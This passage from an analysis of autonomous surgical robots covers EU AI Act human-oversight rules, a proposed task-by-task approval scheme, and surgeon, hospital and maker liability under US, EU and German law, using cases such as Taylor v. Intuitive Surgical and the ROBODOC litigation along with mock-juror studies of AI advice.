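Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest that any of these laws comes to a rule on supervision. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

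- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override it
- stop it in a safe state.

The oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are sensible, although the requirement that a person can stop the robot is demanding when the robot is holding a bleeding vessel shut. They are hard to apply to an actual operation because Article 14 doesn't specify a reaction time, a maximum number of robots per surgeon or where the surgeon must be. One hospital might have a surgeon approve every clip from the console. A second might have the surgeon watch a screen in the operating room, and a third might have a surgeon in another city watch four robots at once. All three surgeons can monitor, override and stop the robots they oversee, but a notified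 body would have to decide whether the third arrangement is "commensurate" with the risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match made by a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent requirement for a surgical robot's actions, such as cutting a bile duct.

Among other duties, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July amendments weakened the separate duty to train staff in AI. Makers and hospitals must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. A hospital could meet that duty without testing whether its surgeons can take over from the robot.

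Technical standards are a better place for such details, but the existing one, IEC 80601-2-77, concentrates on the equipment. The standard, which Chinzei's working group drafted, covers the basic safety and essential performance of "robotically assisted surgical equipment". An engineer can test whether a robot stops on command, but whether a surgeon will give the command in time depends on the task, the display and the surgeon's training, so someone has to test all of these together with the robot.

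The AI Act does not bind the UK or China. The UK's device regulator set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. China puts console robots such as Toumai in its highest risk class, while the United States puts comparable robots in its middle one.

### Approval one task at a time

A fixed number of seconds in a statute would suit some operations badly and soon go out of date. Regulators could instead approve each robot with the form of supervision its maker tested. They could then relax that supervision in stages, one task at a time, for an operation such as gallbladder removal.

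| Stage | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Evidence needed to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels the duct and artery on the screen | Operates as usual | Tests on recorded operations, including unusual anatomy |
| 2 | Holds tissue taut | Does all the clipping and cutting | Simulator runs and trials in living animals |
| 3 | Clips and cuts, but stops for approval each time | Identifies the duct independently, then approves or refuses | A good record at stage 1, 60 operations at stage 2 without an unplanned takeover, and takeover tests with planted failures |
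| 4 | Completes the operation without stopping for approval | Watches in the room and can pause the robot | About 1,000 operations at stage 3 without a wrong proposal, and a randomised trial against surgeons using a teleoperated robot |
| 5 | Operates while one surgeon covers several rooms | Answers calls for help | Logs from stage 4 showing that the robot called for help in time, kept patients safe while waiting and rarely needed a watching surgeon |

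As in the earlier calculations, 60 operations without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 1,000 would rule out a rate above 0.3%. These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator should set the actual requirements according to how much harm an error would do.

Most of the evidence comes from stage 3, in which the robot proposes each clip before the surgeon approves or refuses it. A wrong proposal counts as an error even if the surgeon refuses it and the patient is unharmed, so regulators could measure the robot's error rate without waiting for injuries. Independent reviewers would still need to check a sample of the approved proposals, because the surgeon and the robot can both misidentify the same duct.

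Stage 1 can test whether the robot recognises anatomy but not how the robot moves, because the surgeon's hands determine everything the camera sees.

Each approval should name the task, the kind of patient, the software version and the supervision arrangement. A retrained version could go back to stage 3 for its first few hundred operations while the old version continued at stage 4. If the new version proposed a wrong clip, the hospital could return to the old version.

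Existing law could accommodate most of this. In the United States, 510(k) clearance or De Novo classification would suit the early stages, and premarket approval would suit stage 4. In Europe, the July amendments let makers of AI medical devices test them in real-world conditions before sale, subject to safeguards and the other rules on testing.

Guzman and colleagues propose a similar system of three risk tiers, but they assign a whole product to one tier. They put Versius and MIRA, which surgeons control, in the same high tier as robots that can start an irreversible action by themselves. Assigning a tier to each task would avoid this, since a robot might hold tissue safely and still be unfit to cut it. They also propose trials that measure both patients' results and how hospitals use the robot in practice. Such trials are worth adopting at stage 4, where a surgeon who stops paying attention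 could undo the benefit of a good robot.

The main drawback is delay. Collecting 1,000 cases of an operation that hospitals perform 200 times a year would take five years, and the maker would probably have replaced the software several times by then. Regulators could pool cases from several countries, or count similar tasks from other operations. A country with very few surgeons might reasonably allow stage 4 on weaker evidence, because many of its patients would otherwise have no operation.

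## Who is liable under present law

Suppose a robot with a learned policy is removing a patient's gallbladder under supervised autonomy. It mistakes the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct, and four seconds after the clip applier starts to move, the clip closes on the main duct. The surgeon is watching the screen but doesn't stop the robot. The patient needs a second operation to repair the duct and can't work for months.

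Courts don't seem to have decided a case about an injury caused by an autonomous surgical robot, so lawyers would have to apply rules written for surgeons and ordinary products. In the United States, an injured patient would have to show that someone was careless or that the robot's design or warnings were defective, and a strict form of FDA approval could block most claims against the manufacturer. In the European Union, the manufacturer will probably be the easiest party to sue under a new directive, but the directive covers only robots that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

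| Whom she sues | What she must prove in the United States | What she must prove in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A competent surgeon would have stopped the robot, and in time to prevent the injury | Much the same, under national law |
| Hospital | The hospital is responsible for a careless surgeon, or was careless itself | Much the same, under national law |
| Maker | A defect in the design or warnings caused the injury | The robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the injury |

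### The surgeon and the hospital in a US court

In a malpractice case, the patient must prove that the surgeon fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, explain that the standard has traditionally been the custom of the profession. Some states now use what a reasonable doctor would have done instead. Each side usually brings its own medical experts, and the jury decides which to believe.

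Surgeons have long-established customs for finding a bile duct, but hardly any for supervising a robot that does so. The patient's expert might testify that a competent surgeon would have checked the anatomy before the clip applier moved. The surgeon's expert might reply that these robots often start towards the wrong structure and correct themselves, as SRT-H did, so it was reasonable to wait. With no settled practice, a jury may rely heavily on the maker's instructions for the robot.

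Causation could be harder to prove. Even if the surgeon was distracted, the patient has to show that an attentive surgeon would have prevented the injury. If tests show that most surgeons need five seconds to notice such an error and stop the robot, the surgeon has a good defence when the movement took only four. If the robot had instead paused and the surgeon had approved the wrong duct, the case would be much more like an ordinary bile duct lawsuit, so pausing for approval makes the surgeon easier to sue even though it protects patients.

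The surgeon could also argue that it was reasonable to rely on a robot that injures fewer patients than surgeons do. This argument gets stronger as the robot improves. A patient injured by a rare mistake by a very good robot may therefore find that nobody in the operating room was careless.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, but many American surgeons are not employed by the hospitals where they operate. The patient could instead argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by letting the surgeon supervise the robot after too little practice or while covering another operating room.

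### What lawsuits over robotic surgery have involved

Keenan and colleagues summarise a study of 61 US malpractice cases over robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021. Defendants won 78% of the cases from 2014 onwards. Payments to patients ranged from about $10,000 to $5 million and averaged $1.25 million.

| Claim | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Negligent surgery | 82% |
| Missed or wrong diagnosis | 47% |
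| Delayed treatment | 36% |
| Lack of informed consent | 31% |

Most of the claims were about human error rather than malfunction, as one would expect when surgeons control every movement. This may also reflect what lawyers can prove, because a claim about the device requires testimony from engineers and records held by the manufacturer.

Keenan and colleagues say that cases rose by more than 250% between 2006–2013 and 2014–2021. But their percentages fit a total of 45 cases in the later period, which would leave 16 in the earlier one, a rise of about 180%. Robotic surgery also spread quickly in those years, so the increase doesn't show that an operation became more likely to end in court. Many more malpractice claims settle than reach a jury, and a search of court records will miss most settlements.

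One of the listed cases resembles the hypothetical injury. A da Vinci arm reportedly moved by itself during a gallbladder removal and tore the patient's liver. The patient alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the case settled for $700,000. Settlements leave no ruling on who was responsible, which may be one reason there is so little law on the question.

Courts can also divide the blame. In one case, a woman died because staff missed a bowel leak after her robotic hysterectomy, and a $1.2 million verdict assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital.

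### Warning the doctor and warning the hospital

In the US, a patient can usually sue a robot's maker over a manufacturing fault, a defective design or inadequate warnings. If a robot clipped the wrong duct while working as designed, the dispute would be about the design and the warnings.

Many states require a patient who claims a design defect to offer evidence that a safer design was feasible. The patient's best example would be a robot that waits for the surgeon to approve the duct before placing each clip. The maker might answer that surgeons would soon approve out of habit. To settle the point, the patient would need experts in both surgery and software, and enough of the maker's test data for them to analyze.

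A claim about warnings faces a different obstacle, because makers of medical products can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, whom lawyers call a *learned intermediary*. The doctor then decides what the patient needs to know. If the maker wrote in the manual that the robot sometimes confuses the two ducts and that the surgeon must check each one, the patient's claim about warnings would be much weaker, and the surgeon would seem more at fault for failing to stop the clip.

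In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court limited this protection in that state. In 2008 Scott Bildsten, an experienced surgeon, used da Vinci to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. Bildsten had done two robotic operations with an instructor present, and this was his first without one. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first, to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three lower abdominal operations, and Bildsten didn't use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight.

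Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. He suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death. The surgeon, his partner, their practice and the hospital settled. A jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in its warnings to Bildsten.

The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial, because the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, and it couldn't set sensible requirements for them without knowing the risks. The court compared Intuitive to an aircraft manufacturer, which wouldn't give the manual only to the pilots. It also held that strict liability, not negligence, applies to claims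 about inadequate warnings for such devices.

One judge, Justice Madsen, dissented in part, agreeing that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but arguing that only the hospital could sue over a failure to do so. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The majority has the better argument on safety. The hospital in *Taylor* let surgeons operate alone after two supervised cases, while other hospitals in the state required three or four, and experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 cases to become confident. A surgeon who is keen to start cannot be relied on to tell the hospital that its requirement is too low.

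*Taylor* would most help the woman with the clipped duct if the maker knew how long surgeons take to stop the robot but didn't tell the hospital. She could argue that the hospital would have required more practice or forbidden surgeons to cover two rooms if it had known. Courts outside Washington don't have to follow the ruling.

In makers' favour, the court in *Taylor* also accepted that a jury could treat Bildsten's negligence as a *superseding cause*, a later act that breaks the link between the maker's failure and the injury, because he had ignored specific warnings. A robot's maker could make the same argument about a surgeon who failed to check every clip as instructed. The argument should carry less weight if the maker knew that nobody could check in four seconds.

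### How strict approval can protect the maker

A 1976 federal law bars states from holding medical devices to safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's finding that a design is defective can count as a state requirement, so a patient's right to sue the maker depends on how the FDA authorized the robot for sale.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, which she blamed on a faulty wire. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed because the FDA had cleared the device through its 510(k) process, which mainly checked that it was equivalent to an older device, not that it was safe. The court noted that 510(k) reviews averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a premarket approval.

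*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The catheter had premarket approval, so the maker couldn't change its design in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court held that Riegel's claims about the design and the label would add state requirements to the federal ones, so federal law barred them. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty.

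If the FDA had cleared the gallbladder robot through 510(k), a jury could decide whether the robot should have paused before clipping. If the FDA had instead granted premarket approval to a design without that pause, federal law would probably bar a claim that the robot should have paused. The patient might still have a case if the maker had released a version of the robot's control policy that the approval didn't cover. The law is less settled for robots that enter the market through De Novo classification.

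Stricter approval could therefore leave patients with fewer claims against makers. It should also reduce injuries, which would benefit most patients. But those who are still injured could sue only the surgeon and the hospital, even if neither could have prevented the harm. A regulator that wants premarket approval for autonomous robots should also press for another source of compensation.

Congress could also change the rule. Bills to reverse *Riegel*, first introduced in 2008, did not pass. Two more recent Senate bills would have opposite effects.

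- **The RISE Act**, from June 2025, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their product, provided they publish information about how it works and where it fails.
- **The AI LEAD Act**, from September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

Neither bill seems to have become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them before it ends. The RISE Act would leave most of the liability with the surgeon. The Act is much better suited to a doctor who has time to read an AI's advice and reject it than to a surgeon who has four seconds to stop a robot from placing a clip.

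### The maker under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Two similar robots in the same hospital could therefore fall under different laws. Because the directive counts software as a product, a patient injured by an older robot might argue that a new version of its learned policy, released in 2027, is a separate product covered by the new directive.

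Under the new rules, the patient has to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but she doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take all the circumstances into account, including any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

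It isn't clear how this test applies to a robot that outperforms surgeons. The patient would argue that nobody expects a surgical robot to clip the main bile duct, while the maker would argue that all surgeons and robots sometimes make this mistake and that its robot makes it least often. If courts accept the maker's argument, patients injured by the best robots may get no compensation from the maker, even though the directive doesn't require proof of fault.

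The maker could also argue that its robot is safe when a surgeon supervises it, as the instructions require. But courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that a supervisor will sometimes miss a four-second error. Makers that have tested how quickly surgeons take over could defend their design much more easily.

The directive makes the patient's case easier to prove in several ways.

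- **Disclosure.** Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the maker has to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's log and its test results. The court can protect trade secrets, and can order the maker to present the evidence in a form that people can understand.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds that evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction.
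- **Presumed cause.** If the robot was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Technical complexity.** If she still faces excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. Clipping the wrong duct may not count as an obvious malfunction, since surgeons do it too. The rule on complexity looks more useful to an injured patient, because even engineers may be unable to explain why a neural network mistook one duct for another.

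A German case under the old rules shows how such help could matter. A woman's artificial hip had to come out about four years after surgery because a part inside it had broken, according to the law firm reuschlaw. She lost her case against the manufacturer because she had to prove a specific defect and couldn't, as another firm, Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, explains. Under the new rules, she might have argued that a hip that breaks after four years has obviously malfunctioned.

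In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice made it easier for patients with pacemakers and implanted defibrillators to prove a defect. It ruled that a potential defect could make every device of the same model defective, according to Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015). The same reasoning might apply to learned policies, since robots running the same version share its errors.

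Under the European Union directive, a maker remains fully liable when a defect and someone else's mistake, such as the surgeon's failure to stop the robot, together cause the harm. The maker can't limit its liability to the patient by contract, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the surgeon or hospital. In *Taylor*, by contrast, the surgeon's negligence could have cleared the maker altogether.

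Makers are normally not liable for defects that arose after sale. They lose that defence if the cause was a software update within their control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may keep or adopt some exceptions to this defence. The argument would be weak if the maker could have found the error by testing the robot on more patients with unusual ducts.

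If one company built the robot and another wrote the learned policy, a patient harmed by a defect in the policy could claim the full amount from either. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's introduction treats AI developers as manufacturers. If the maker is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its representative in the EU. A hospital could become liable as a manufacturer if it retrained the policy on its own patients without the maker's consent and made the robot more dangerous.

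### Surgeons and hospitals under European national law

The Product Liability Directive leaves malpractice to the member states. In Germany, as in the United States, the patient generally has to prove a breach of the standard of care that caused the injury. The two countries differ mainly in who judges the surgeon. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

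German law also presumes an error when the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, such as a loose cable or other faulty equipment. This presumption probably wouldn't apply when a learned policy misidentifies a duct, because the hospital can neither inspect how the policy makes decisions nor correct it.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made negligence claims easier for patients. If a hospital had breached a duty of care, such as a duty to supervise the robot properly, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the robot's harmful action. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Patients who sue a surgeon or hospital therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

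Member states must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The German government approved a bill for this in December 2025. Delay matters to patients because a directive alone doesn't give one private party rights against another. In a country that missed the deadline, a patient might have to rely on the old national law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

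### The German ROBODOC cases

The nearest real precedent for the invented injury comes from Germany, where about 10,000 patients had hip operations with ROBODOC between 1994 and 2004. According to *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007), the FDA had not approved the robot at the time because the maker lacked the human studies that US law required, but German law didn't require such trials before sale. One Frankfurt hospital did 4,931 of the operations and told patients on its website that there were no complications specific to the robot.

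Opinion changed after the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical article in January 2003. Erna-Maria Götz, who had been left with a permanent limp, founded a campaign for injured patients that month. Within about a year, no German hospital was using ROBODOC. In April 2004, experts working for the health insurers reviewed 60 publications and concluded that the method was experimental at best.

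KevinMD's *Nobody's safe* (2005) reports that some patients sued the maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, calling the robot "defective and dangerous". The company was already in financial trouble, so even a patient who won might have struggled to collect. Others sued their doctors and hospitals, and some of the cases were still in court in 2007.

One of them reached Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, which decided it in *VI ZR 323/04* (2006). The patient had her hip replaced in September 1995 in a five-and-a-half-hour operation. The robot helped the surgeon fit the implant exactly as planned, but a nerve was damaged, and she had trouble with her leg and foot from then on.

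The court found no malpractice. Doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and its known and suspected risks against standard treatment. The lower court's expert had testified that a surgeon can't always avoid stretching the nerve and that the length of the operation didn't indicate a mistake.

The patient did better on consent, but still lost. The court held that doctors who use a new method must make it unmistakably clear that it may carry unknown risks, so that the patient can decide whether to accept them or choose the old method, whose risks are known. Her doctors had told her that the method was new but hadn't given her this warning. However, they had told her that a hip replacement could damage nerves. Since she had accepted that risk and it was the one that materialised, she couldn't claim compensation for the missing warning.

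This reasoning would probably defeat a similar claim by the woman with the clipped duct. Surgeons routinely warn patients that gallbladder surgery can injure the bile duct. If her surgeon warned her, it might not matter in a German court that nobody told her a learned policy could fail in unknown ways. The rule on consent mainly helps patients who suffer an injury that nobody mentioned. It gives hospitals little reason to explain the robot properly, because most of the injuries the robot causes will be ones that surgeons cause too.

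### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A surgeon who stops a robot and then injures the patient faces a different legal risk from one who lets the robot continue. The best evidence on how jurors would judge the two surgeons comes from experiments about drugs and scans.

Tobia and colleagues showed 2,000 US adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany.

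| Doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts standard advice | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejects unusual advice | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Accepts unusual advice | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects standard advice | High | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

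In 2020, US adults rated doctors who gave the same dose about 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other one. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to about 0.4 points. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern held, but the penalty for disagreeing with the AI was much smaller. Different companies recruited the 2020 and 2023 participants, so the smaller gap may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

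The German doctors' views matter because German courts rely on experts like them. They were more lenient overall, and they judged a doctor who followed unusual AI advice as favourably as one who followed standard advice. Nearly all ratings in both studies were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor had acted reasonably.

In a study of more than 1,300 people, participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said this could leave the radiologist worse off than having no AI.

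Applied to surgery, these results suggest that a surgeon is legally safer leaving the robot alone. If the surgeon stops the robot on its way to the correct duct and then clips the wrong one by hand, jurors will probably be harsher than if there had been no robot. If the surgeon lets the robot clip the wrong duct, the surgeon has in effect accepted its judgement, which jurors tend to forgive. Where the robot is better than the surgeon, this incentive would discourage some harmful overrides, but it would also discourage overrides that save patients from the robot's mistakes.

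The comparison is loose because the doctors in these stories had time to think and made an active choice. A surgeon who fails to react within four seconds may seem unlucky to some jurors and inattentive to others. Participants also read a short story alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case. Neither drug study tested how jurors respond when they learn that the machine has a better record than the doctor.

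A surgeon's routine may also affect the verdict. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The study had only 282 participants, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. A surgeon could do the equivalent by identifying the duct on the screen before the robot shows its choice, and having the log record both.

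Earlier work by the same team found that jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, according to Penn State. Those rates may not help a surgeon who overrides a robot that rarely errs. A jury told that the robot picks the wrong duct once in a thousand operations could easily decide that the surgeon should have trusted it. The surgeon's lawyer would need to show what the robot was about to do in that patient and why it looked wrong at the time.
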